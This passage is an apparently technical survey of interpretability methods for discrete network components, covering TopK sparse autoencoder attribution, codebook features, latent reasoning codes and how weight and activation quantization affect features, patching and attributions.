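| The same model and layers, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last row shows results for autoencoders without top-k selection. Removing a feature still pushed at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change in coefficients. With ReLU, a feature's coefficient rises continuously from zero when it switches on, while in a TopK autoencoder it jumps from zero to a value near the cutoff. The problem therefore comes from the size of this jump rather than from switching itself.

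Keeping all the scores is not enough without selecting again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the margin graph had a median error of 0.033 over all interventions, pooled across the three strengths. The error was 0.516 when Li kept every predicted score but compared it with the old cutoff. Selecting again also improved integrated gradients and the exact recomputation of softmax weights, because both predict scores well but do not change the selection by themselves.

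On a graphics processor, the margin graph took 3.5 times as long as recomputing the true coefficients for the 48 interventions Li timed at one position. It also assumes that the scores respond linearly, which fails for large interventions. When Li removed all 16 selected features at once in Pythia-70M, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection had errors of at most 0.124.

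### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li also tested whether the more accurate coefficients predict the model's behavior on a subject-verb agreement task. Li removed a feature at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and recorded the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Li then wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into the unmodified model at layer 4 and compared the resulting change with the recorded one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 0.237.

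The worked example shows how this can happen if the directions of features 2 and 3 are perpendicular and have length 1. Swapping the two features changes the autoencoder's reconstruction by a vector of length 4.2, even though the score that caused the swap moved by only 0.2. The model's activation is the reconstruction plus a residual the autoencoder doesn't capture. If the activation has hardly moved, the residual must have changed by almost the same amount as the reconstruction, in the opposite direction. Li's patch inserted the new coefficients but kept the old residual, so it included the reconstruction's change without the residual's change that cancels it. The standard graph's coefficients are 97% wrong in the example, but they change the activation by only 0.2, which may be closer to what the model did.

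In the public TopK pairs, features entering and leaving the top k typically caused a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the activation. The same problem affects predictions that pass through several layers. When Li converted the predicted coefficients of a middle layer back into an activation and continued from there, the error at the third layer was 0.999 with the margin graph and 0.884 with the standard one. The error was 0.053 when Li instead followed the derivatives through the model's own activations, without the middle autoencoder.

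The output test covers one task and one pair of autoencoders, but the reason for its result is general. The unmodified model contains no autoencoder, so top-k selection is irrelevant to predicting how an intervention changes the model's output. Predicting which features the intervention switches on or off does require recomputing the selection. In a mixture-of-experts model, leaving out this step gives wrong predictions of both the active experts and the change in output.

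### Features near the cutoff

A feature close to the cutoff can also disappear without an intervention. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines TopK features when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. Some features that look interpretable on their strongest examples drop out, especially rare ones, and a small margin over the cutoff predicts which features will. A zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent from the model's activation, and it is useful to check the feature's score before selection.

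The cutoff also exaggerates differences between autoencoders. Li trained six pairs of autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, then tried to reconstruct one pair's attribution graph from another's by writing each feature as a combination of several features in the other pair. This recovered 85% of the graph (measured by its squared entries) with all of the other pair's features, but only 47% with just the selected ones. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of this drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Two graphs may therefore look different largely because similar features fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

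## Learned codebooks and tokenized latents

A codebook passes later layers only the chosen entries from a fixed list, without the strengths that a TopK autoencoder keeps for its selected features. The hidden layer then has the same structure as the input text, where a token's number determines its embedding, except that the model selects the codes based on its own activations.

### How vector quantization works

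Vector quantization is the step that snaps an activation to a code. An encoder first computes a continuous activation h as usual. The model then measures the distance from h to each of the K vectors c₁, …, c_K in the codebook and finds the index of the nearest one,

a = argminₖ ‖h − cₖ‖.

It replaces h with c_a and passes c_a on to later layers.

Suppose the codebook contains A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and h is (0.6, 0.5). The distance from h is 0.64 to A and 0.78 to B, so the output is A. The margin, which is the distance from h to the boundary between the two codes, is 0.07. Moving h to (0.55, 0.52) leaves the output at A. Moving it from its original position to (0.5, 0.6) switches the output to B. This second change moves h by 0.14 and the output by 1.41, ten times as far.

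Training usually relies on the straight-through estimator, which Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, write as h + sg[c_a − h], where sg marks a term that training treats as a constant. They also add the loss

‖sg[h] − c_a‖² + β‖h − sg[c_a]‖².

The left term moves the code toward the activations assigned to it, and the right term keeps those activations close to the code.

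As with rounding, the true gradient of a later score F with respect to h is zero almost everywhere, but its gradient with respect to c_a, after the lookup, is generally not zero. ∇F(c_a) · (c_b − c_a) therefore estimates the effect of swapping code a for code b, with the same weakness as for word tokens. Measuring the effect exactly takes one run of the model per swap, so with 512 codes a researcher can try every alternative at one position in 511 runs.

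### Networks finetuned to use codes

Codebooks represent an activation as a short list of on-or-off states, which should be easier to label and control than a continuous vector. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tested this by adding codebooks to transformers and finetuning the models. Each codebook selects the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation and replaces the activation with their unweighted sum. The codebooks sit after the attention heads, the MLPs or both, so they restrict what each of these components adds to the residual stream.

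Very little information gets through a codebook. Choosing one code from a list of 10,000 transmits at most 14 bits, and choosing a set of eight transmits at most 91. A vector of 1,024 four-bit numbers can hold 4,096 bits.

One task uses a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to 10 others with equal probability, and a small transformer reads the sequence of states one digit at a time. The other tasks use children's stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). The table gives the percentage of valid transitions for the state machine and the next-token accuracy for the language tasks.

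| Task and model size | Codebooks | With codebooks | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine, 4 layers | Attention, k = 1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| State machine, 4 layers | Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 63.7 | 96.8 |
| State machine, 4 layers | Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
| State machine, 4 layers | Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| TinyStories, 21M parameters | Attention, k = 8 | 57.9 | 59.3 |
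| WikiText, 410M parameters | Attention, k = 8 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| WikiText, 410M parameters | Attention, k = 64 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| WikiText, 410M parameters | MLP, k = 100 | 42.5 | 50.5 |

The loss of accuracy is small in some settings, but it is larger in the models that are easiest to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues' WikiText model with k = 8 is about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. But they ran their state-machine interventions on the model with k = 1 everywhere, which had lost a third of its accuracy.

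In the state-machine model, some codes respond to particular states. One code in an MLP layer, for example, responds to the 0 in state 40. As detectors of states, such codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. In 500 random swaps, the MLP codes for one state were replaced with those for another and the rest of the model was rerun. The prediction moved almost entirely to what the model predicts for the new state. Changing the codes in a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers store the state. Swapping one code at a time would therefore underestimate the effect of every code.

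For the language models, they looked for codes that respond throughout a text on one topic, then switched those codes on at every token while the model wrote. They replaced either the least similar of the eight selected codes or all eight with the topic code. The table shows the percentage of WikiText generations that mention the topic.

| Topic | No intervention | Least similar code replaced | All eight replaced |
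|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Eight copies of one code are not a valid state, because the model always selects eight different codes. The strongest results on WikiText therefore come from an input that later layers never receive in normal use. Replacing one code is closer to normal operation. It had a modest effect on the movie and song topics, but on TinyStories it raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%.

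Even a single codebook entry may not be a valid internal state. In the state-machine model, the first MLP layer used only 11 of its 10,000 codes on the evaluation data, and the later MLP layers used between 247 and 1,027. Inserting an unused code would test the model on an internal state it apparently never produces. What a code means can also depend on position, since the same layer may store different information at the first and second digits of a state.

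The codes also describe the finetuned network rather than the original. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the WikiText model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%. The original model's activations do not fit the codebooks well, and finetuning changes the model until its activations do.

### Codes as a description of an unchanged model

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a codebook on a language model's activations without changing the model. Their tool quantizes activations from layer 8 into codes and reconstructs the activations of layer 12. The aim is to produce one list of concepts by merging information that the residual stream carries through several layers. But the decoder also receives the activations from before quantization, so the codes need not contain everything needed for the reconstruction.

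Their main test uses a continuous ablation. For each text, they find the code e nearest to the most important token and remove its direction from the activation x that represents the whole text:

x′ = x − (x · e)e/‖e‖².

A small classifier, trained on unaltered activations, then predicts the label from x′. A large fall in accuracy counts as evidence that the code matters. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, accuracy fell to 7.8%, compared with 62.7% when directions found by clustering were removed instead. Removing a random direction had little effect.

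The 7.8% accuracy suggests that the projection pushed activations across to the other class rather than just removing information. Reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information would be right about half the time, but this one was wrong on 92% of them. The measure is also unstable. When sparse autoencoders replaced the codebook, accuracy was 23% with 2,048 features and 87% with 4,096. A codebook trained on layer 8 alone gave 9.5%, which is within the margin of error of the cross-layer result.

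The test doesn't change one code into another or feed the altered activation back into the language model, so it measures whether a direction is useful to a separate classifier. In a small study using 19 reviews, 14 people guessed the model's prediction from a cloud of the words that share a code. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% when the word clouds came from clustering.

### The codes of a game-playing agent

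The best-known negative result concerns IRIS, an agent from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*. IRIS learns to play inside its own simulation of a game. An autoencoder turns each frame into codes from a list of 512, and a transformer predicts the next codes.

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined whether each code represents a particular thing in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They collected 127,434 steps of play and used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap for every code in every frame. Grad-CAM multiplies a layer's activations by their average gradients, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. They applied it where the codes enter the decoder, masking all codes except the one under study. They then cropped each frame to the bright regions of the heatmap and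 compared the crops with an image classifier.

If a code always stood for the same thing, such as water, its crops should look alike. For most codes, the crops were barely more similar to each other than random crops were. Only a handful of codes were consistent, including those for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the inventory. Some codes had several separate clusters of crops. Some pairs of codes were very consistent when they appeared together, but the two most frequent pairs each occurred in only about 0.1% of frames, and one of them came from a single episode.

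Some of this inconsistency may come from the method. Grad-CAM produced an all-zero heatmap in 90% of cases, and Eaton and colleagues dropped those cases, so their conclusion depends on only a tenth of the uses of the codes. A blank heatmap does not mean that the code had no effect on the picture, because any code whose weighted gradients are negative everywhere would produce one. Masking the other codes also makes the decoder produce an image from a single code, which never happens in play.

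The decoder runs after the code is selected, so a gradient taken there describes how a small change in the code's vector would affect the output. It does not show which parts of the frame led to the code's selection, although Eaton and colleagues interpret the heatmaps' bright regions that way. The comparison of crops may also be weak, because the classifier learned from photographs and may not distinguish the small drawings in Crafter.

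Other evidence supports their conclusion independently of Grad-CAM. The training objective only requires the codes to reconstruct the frame together, so it does not favor using one code per object. The encoder is also deep enough for every code to depend on the whole frame. And the method did find consistent codes for water and grass, so it can detect consistency in at least some cases.

A direct test would be to swap one code in a real frame for another, decode both versions and compare the pictures. Eaton and colleagues did not do this, so it is unknown how much of the inconsistency comes from Grad-CAM. Their result is also compatible with the success of Codebook Features, because they assessed nearly all of their codes, while Tamkin and colleagues steered with codes chosen for looking meaningful. Tamkin and colleagues also found codes with no discernible pattern.

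### Replacing a code with "unknown"

To swap a code, a researcher must choose which other code to insert. A neutral replacement is more convenient for testing only whether a code matters, but a codebook has no entry that stands for missing information. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) add an "unknown" token for this purpose in *EXCODER*. They convert sensor recordings into codes, each covering 25 time steps, and train a classifier on the codes. During training they replace 10% or 15% of the codes with the unknown token, so the classifier learns to work when codes are missing.

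Several attribution methods replace codes with an "unknown" token. Integrated gradients uses a sequence of only these tokens as its baseline. RISE replaces random sets of codes with the token and scores each code by the average class probability when that code is kept. The saliency method sums the absolute gradients for each code's vector, so it needs no replacement. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered inputs.

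Hahn and colleagues compare the methods by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measuring how much more the classifier's performance falls than when they remove random parts. The table averages their published scores for heartbeat and welding data, over four models with learned codes and four that read the raw recordings. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Raw recordings | Learned codes |
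|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With codes, the two methods that replace whole parts of the input do best and integrated gradients does worst, as one would expect if the points between "unknown" and a real code are uninformative. However, the test removes codes by the same operation RISE uses to rank them, which may favor RISE. Individual scores also vary widely, and on a third dataset, from machine tools, most are close to zero. The rankings from LIME and RISE were more stable than the gradient-based ones when Hahn and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points.

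Training replaces at most about 15% of the codes with the "unknown" token on average, so inputs with many more of these tokens are unlike those the model was trained on. The baseline for integrated gradients replaces every code, and the removal test moves further from the training conditions with each code it replaces.

### Codes in place of written reasoning

Some recent models reason in codes instead of words. Chang and colleagues built Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), in which a vision network compresses images of written solutions into vectors and replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codes. They add these codes to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to write a few of them before its answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model used about 6 codes, compared with 127 tokens for written reasoning. Its accuracy was 48.0% after supervised training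 and 63.3% after reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 81.2% with written reasoning and 26.2% when trained to answer immediately.

Chang and colleagues argue that the codes are interpretable because a separate decoder can translate them back into text. In one example, a runner does three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The decoded text includes the steps 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, which is the correct number, but gives the distance in miles instead of meters. Elsewhere the decoder changes a character's name from Eliza to Ethan. Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential. The translation is evidence that the codes contain the steps of a solution, but the model's answer might not depend on those steps.

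Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested whether the answer depends on the codes. They compared DLR after supervised training with Render-of-Thought, which generates 32 continuous vectors before answering, and with their own continuous system, CALR. They changed only the latent states, the codes or vectors that stand in for written reasoning, and kept the question in place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 300 problems. In the last row, they instead kept the latent states and hid the question from the answering step.

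| Intervention | Render-of-Thought (continuous) | DLR (discrete) | CALR (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
| States from another problem | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| One fixed sequence for all problems | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
| States deleted | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Question hidden, states kept | 2 | 1 | 61.9 |

When Wei and colleagues delete DLR's codes, it solves at most six fewer problems out of 300. The model answers from the question and bypasses the codes. Random vectors also make almost no difference, which strengthens this conclusion because they are not valid codes.

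Deleting Render-of-Thought's latent vectors cuts its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem leaves 98% of its answers unchanged. The system needs something that resembles its usual vectors in those positions, and the content hardly matters. The deletion result alone would have wrongly suggested that the system reasons in these vectors. Deletion creates an arrangement that was absent from training, so the resulting failure reveals little about what the vectors contain.

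Swapping changes accuracy by at most one point in both Render-of-Thought and DLR, even though one fails without its latent states and the other hardly needs them. Swapping alone would therefore have made the two systems look the same.

Judging the systems only by reading their states would have favored DLR over Render-of-Thought. Wei and colleagues decoded each system's states into text and counted how many steps of the reference solution appeared. They recovered 53% of the steps from DLR's codes, compared with 13% when they matched the text against another problem's solution. They recovered 1% from Render-of-Thought in both cases. DLR's codes therefore contain reasoning about the specific problem, but DLR's answers do not depend on that reasoning.

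Gradients, which measure only the response to small changes, rank the systems incorrectly. Wei and colleagues divided the size of the answer loss's gradient with respect to the latent states by the size of its gradient with respect to the question. The ratio was 1.12 for Render-of-Thought, 0.26 for CALR and 0.13 for DLR, which would suggest that Render-of-Thought relies on its latent states the most. However, CALR is the only one of the three whose answers depend on the content of the latent states.

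### Why the answers bypass the codes

These results do not show that discreteness causes the bypass. The systems also differ in training and in the number of latent states, and Render-of-Thought does not use the content of its states even though they are continuous. Wei and colleagues attribute the bypass to the training objective. In both earlier systems, the model has access to the question while it learns to answer, and a separate part of the training makes the latent states represent a solution. Nothing requires the answer to use that solution. CALR's training includes a step in which the model must answer from the latent states without the question, which also helps explain why CALR does so well when the question is hidden.

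The codes may still have helped during training. DLR answers 51% of the problems correctly without its codes, about twice the accuracy that Chang and colleagues report for a model trained to answer immediately. The figures come from different evaluations, but the gap is large. Learning to predict the codes may improve how the model processes the question, even if it does not use the codes afterward.

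Wei and colleagues tested only their own reproduction of DLR, without the later reinforcement learning stage. That stage could make the answer depend on the codes, but its rewards do not require this. For one reward, a second model answers the question with the help of the decoded text. This encourages codes that decode into a useful solution, whether or not the original model uses them.

Wei and colleagues also ran a more specific swap on CALR, which generates its 32 vectors in four blocks. They paired problems that have the same final answer but a different first result. Suppose one problem's first step gives 12 and the remaining steps add 8, for an answer of 20, while a second problem's first step gives 15 and its answer is also 20. If a block carries the first result, inserting the second problem's block into the first problem should produce 15 + 8 = 23, which is not the answer to either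 problem.

They replaced the second block and had the model regenerate the last two. The output matched the predicted answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. When they changed the block only for the answering step and kept the original later blocks, the match rate was 0.8%. The inserted result therefore reaches the answer through the blocks the model generates afterward. When the inserted block came from a problem with the same first result but a different final answer, the model still answered the original problem correctly in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, as often as when they reinserted the problem's own block. This swap uses only states that the model generated and requires no gradient, so researchers could also apply it to discrete codes.

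## Quantized weights and activations

Quantization rounds each number separately, whereas a codebook replaces a whole vector at once. Engineers usually quantize a model after training to save memory and computation, so most quantized models have a full-precision original. Interpretability researchers mostly study the original, and their findings may not hold for the quantized version that people run.

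### Rounding to a grid

The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, replaces each number with the closest multiple of a step size s. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, write it for an activation vector h and b bits as

Q(h)ⱼ = s · clip(round(hⱼ/s), −q, q), with q = 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 and s = α · max|hⱼ| / q.

The clip function limits the rounded integer to the range from −q to q. The clipping ratio α is at most 1. At α = 1 the grid just reaches the largest entry, and lowering α makes the grid finer but clips the largest values. With four bits, q is 7, so the grid has 15 values. The table shows two examples with α = 1.

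| Activation | Step | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 2.6, −0.4, 0.8) | 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5, −0.5, 1.0) |
| (14, 2.6, −0.4, 0.8) | 2 | (14, 2, 0, 0) |

Multiplying the first entry by four makes the quantization step four times as large, so the last two entries round to zero even though their unquantized values have not changed.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applies almost the same formula to weights, with a separate step size for each output of a layer. GPTQ, a common alternative, rounds weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original.

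### Rounded weights and rounded activations

A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. Rounding the weights to Ŵ changes the output to Ŵx but adds no jumps as x varies, so attribution patching and integrated gradients should work about as well on the quantized model as on the original. However, an explanation of one model may be inaccurate for the other. Suppose the weights for one output are (0.70, 0.24, −0.06). Rounding them to four bits gives a step of 0.1 and the weights (0.7, 0.2, −0.1). Raising the third input by 1 then lowers the output by 0.06 in the original model and by 0.1 in the quantized one.

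Rounding the activations introduces jumps into the computation, because the layer now produces W·Q(x). In the second row of the table, the gradient with respect to the second entry is zero, as it is for any rounding. The gradient with respect to the first entry is nonzero, because that entry is the largest and sets the step size. Raising it from 14 to 14.7 increases the step size to 2.1 and moves the second rounded value from 2 to 2.1. An exact gradient would therefore attribute the second rounded value to the first entry and none of it to the second. The straight-through estimator avoids this mistake but still ignores the jumps.

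### Features after weight rounding

Duan tested whether sparse autoencoder features survive weight rounding. He ran the original and the quantized model on the same text, encoded both sets of activations with the same autoencoder, and calculated each feature's correlation between the two. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The next table compares survival with the change in perplexity, the usual measure of a quantized model's quality. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

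| Bits | Perplexity change, Pythia-70M | Features surviving | Perplexity change, Gemma-2-2B | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. In a second evaluation that gave the model more context, perplexity also improved by 3.5% at 6 bits, although barely half of the features survived. Most losses at 6 bits were partial, and none of Gemma's features fell below a correlation of 0.5.

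The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence because the full-precision model performed so badly. Its perplexity was 459 in the first evaluation and 46 in the second, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Something in the setup made Gemma predict text poorly, and rounding may not help a model that is working normally. The feature activations come from the same pipeline as the perplexity of 459, so the survival rates could also change if the setup were corrected. The Pythia-70M results support a more modest version of the claim. At 7 bits, the model's perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of its features degraded.

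A test of a deployed method also suggests that perplexity can miss damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the weights of Qwen3-8B to four bits with AWQ, which protects the most influential weights. Perplexity rose from 19.9 to 21.0, but the model's accuracy at recalling a value paired with a key earlier in the prompt fell from 48.0% to 38.3%.

The survival rates depend on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features pass at 0.8 and 44% pass at 0.95. The rates also measure when a feature is active rather than what it does, and Duan did not test whether degraded features still have the same effect on the output. Some weak features may only have crossed the autoencoder's cutoff, as features do in top-k selection.

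Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found milder effects with widely used 8-bit and 4-bit methods. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4%, and the number of neurons that are almost never active hardly changed. They also used integrated gradients to count the neurons that contribute most to answers on a set of yes/no questions, defined as those with an attribution above 80% of the largest in their layer. The table gives totals for the first, middle and last layers.

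| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1,104 | 1,154 | 966 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,393 | 1,279 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,942 | 5,100 | 4,693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,765 | 3,878 | 4,111 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,113 | 1,479 | 1,487 |

Totals can be similar even when different neurons matter or when the count within a layer changes. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, the count fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits. These results are therefore compatible with Duan's, which track individual features. Duan's 4-bit setting is also much harsher than a typical deployed one, since it raised Pythia's perplexity to almost five times its original value.

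### Attribution maps before and after rounding

Quantization can change the explanations of individual predictions even if the predictions stay accurate. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers that distinguished pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles. They compared heatmaps of the important image regions before and after rounding. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and LIME, which uses altered inputs. The table gives the average correlation with the full-precision model's heatmap.

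| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitively accurate at 8 bits, but its LIME maps differed greatly from the originals. LIME's random sampling is probably not the main reason, because it would also have lowered the correlations for DenseNet161. Only the weights are rounded, so the gradients in Grad-CAM are valid for both versions of each network, and differences between the maps reflect differences between the networks. The architecture mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161 at 4 bits stayed closer to its original than every other network except VGG19 did at 8 bits.

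### Patching full-precision activations into a quantized model

Patching can show whether a quantized model still uses the same mechanism as the original. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" in Llama-3.1-8B. The original model answered 7,777 prompts correctly. A version with weights rounded to four bits by GPTQ answered 5,661 of these correctly and the other 2,116 incorrectly, and a two-bit version answered almost none correctly.

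For the 2,116 failures, they copied the original model's residual stream vector at one layer and position into the quantized model and ran the remaining quantized layers. In the four-bit model, copying the vector at an early layer and the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) substantially raised the probability of the right answer. This position is also where the original model's recall of facts depends on the subject. The later layers of the four-bit model can therefore still use the original model's vector. In the two-bit model, the same copy had almost no effect.

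They also set the vector at each layer and position to zero in every version and mapped the resulting fall in the right answer's probability. The original and four-bit models show effects at the same positions and layers, though the effects are weaker in the four-bit model. Zero is not a valid state, but a similar response to the same artificial change is still evidence that the two models work alike. The two-bit map shows no clear structure, but this is weak evidence because the right answer's probability was already near zero and could barely fall. The patching result is more informative about the two-bit model because the probability could have risen.

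Other measurements support the contrast. At the last token of the subject, the two-bit model reversed the sign of more than 30% of the inputs that switch MLP neurons on and off. Its most active 1% of neurons had an overlap of only about 0.1 with the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four-bit model's MLP outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's, even on prompts it failed. Rounding only the first two layers to two bits, with the other 30 in full precision, lowered accuracy from 100% to 5.3% on the 2,116 prompts, and to 41.7% on the prompts that the four-bit model answers correctly.

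Zhou and colleagues conclude that four-bit rounding weakens a mechanism but leaves it intact, whereas two-bit rounding destroys it. As further evidence, they report that keeping the first two layers at eight bits and the rest at four restored 67.9% of the lost answers. Part of this recovery may be a selection effect, because they chose prompts that fail under one particular pattern of rounding errors, and any other pattern would probably recover some of them. A control that changes the rounding without making it more precise would show how many prompts recover for this reason alone.

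### Treating rounding error as noise

If rounding only adds noise, a researcher could ignore the individual steps and analyze the smooth original model with a small random disturbance. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this idea for rounded activations. Let ε = Q(h) − h be the rounding error. The noise model predicts that the loss L changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σⱼ Fⱼ εⱼ², with Fⱼ = E[(∂L/∂hⱼ)²],

where E is an average over the data.

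The formula starts from the same Taylor series as attribution patching, ∇L · ε + ½ εᵀHε, and simplifies it in three steps. The first-order term drops out because it averages to zero if the error is independent of the gradient. Only the diagonal of H is kept, which leaves out interactions between errors in different coordinates. The average squared gradient replaces the diagonal, up to a constant factor. The derivatives are taken of the loss before rounding, so the rounding step's zero gradient does not affect them.

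The result depends on the size of each error but not on its sign, so two substitutes should do the same damage as the real error: Gaussian noise of the same average size in each coordinate, and the real error with every sign chosen at random. Sathyanarayanan and Xu inserted each substitute into the residual stream at a single layer in models from four families. In the induction test, the model must copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The retrieval test is the key-value task described above. The table gives the median share of the original accuracy that remained.

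| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 68.1% | 27.2% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise, same size as 3-bit error | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| Rounding to 3 bits after a rotation | 98.0% | 69.4% |

The noise model clearly fails here. Three-bit rounding eliminated both abilities, while errors of exactly the same size but with random signs preserved more than two-thirds of the induction accuracy. Randomizing a growing fraction of the signs steadily raised accuracy until it matched the Gaussian control.

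The signs matter because of what Sathyanarayanan and Xu call the deadzone, where any value smaller than half a step becomes zero. The error on such a value is −hⱼ, which cancels it exactly. In the four-number example, the errors in the last two entries are 0.4 and −0.8, which cancel −0.4 and 0.8. With a random sign, each of these values would be as likely to double as to become zero, and its average would stay the same. The difference also appears in autoencoder features, where four-bit rounding lowered total activation by about 2.3%, while noise of the same size raised it by about 2.2%.

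### The crest factor and rotation

A few very large values make the deadzone worse because they widen the step for every other value. The crest factor measures how large the largest value is relative to the rest by dividing it by the root-mean-square of all the values. In five models, the inputs to the linear layers had average crest factors of 7.5 to 47.2. The highest were at the second matrix of the MLP, where four-bit rounding would turn 93% to 98% of the values into zeros. Those values account for 19% to 31% of the input's energy, which is the sum of its squared values.

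Many quantization methods therefore rotate the activations before rounding and undo the rotation afterward. They often use a Hadamard matrix, which has only 1 and −1 as entries, so each output combines all the inputs. The four-by-four version turns (14, 2.6, −0.4, 0.8) into (8.5, 5.1, 8.1, 6.3), which reduces the rounding step from 2 to about 1.2. Rounding this vector and rotating it back gives (14.0, 3.0, −0.6, 0.6). Direct rounding would have set the last two entries to zero.

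After a full rotation, the crest factors fell to between 3.5 and 3.9, about the same as for Gaussian random numbers. About a fifth of the values in the MLP input still became zero, but they carried only 0.5% of the energy. Gaussian noise then did 81% to 121% as much damage to induction as the real error. It was less reliable on retrieval, where it did only 59% as much damage in Llama-3.2-3B and 63% in Gemma-2-2B.

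Noise can also do more damage than the rounding it stands in for. The full-precision Llama-3.2-3B answered 777 of 2,000 factual questions correctly without any supporting text. It lost 227 of those answers with rotated four-bit rounding, 242 with the same errors given random signs, and 506 with Gaussian noise. Perplexity was almost the same with Gaussian noise as with the real error. After rotation, the signs of the errors no longer matter on this test, but the distribution of their sizes does. Researchers who use noise in place of rounding should therefore keep the size of each error.

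An incomplete rotation can produce a misleading result. In Qwen3-4B, one input has a width for which a standard tool has no Hadamard matrix, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated it in separate blocks. Its crest factor stayed at 7.0. Gaussian noise then damaged retrieval 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as the actual rounding error, which seemed to lie outside the directions that retrieval depends on. This effect disappeared with a full-width matrix, which reduced the ratio to between 0.85 and 0.96.

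The crest factor is a useful warning, but it does not predict how much rounding will degrade a model. Among unrotated models, Qwen3-1.7B showed the clearest loss of retrieval from text relative to its perplexity. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such gap, even though rounding removed more of its MLP input's energy than it did in Qwen3-1.7B.

### Locating the damage from rounded activations

In an appendix, Sathyanarayanan and Xu used patching to find where rounding activations causes the loss of retrieval. They first ranked attention heads by attribution patching in the quantized model, using a straight-through gradient. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used these estimates only for ranking because the estimates for individual heads added up to more than the total loss. They then measured the effects exactly by restoring heads to their full-precision values on separate prompts.

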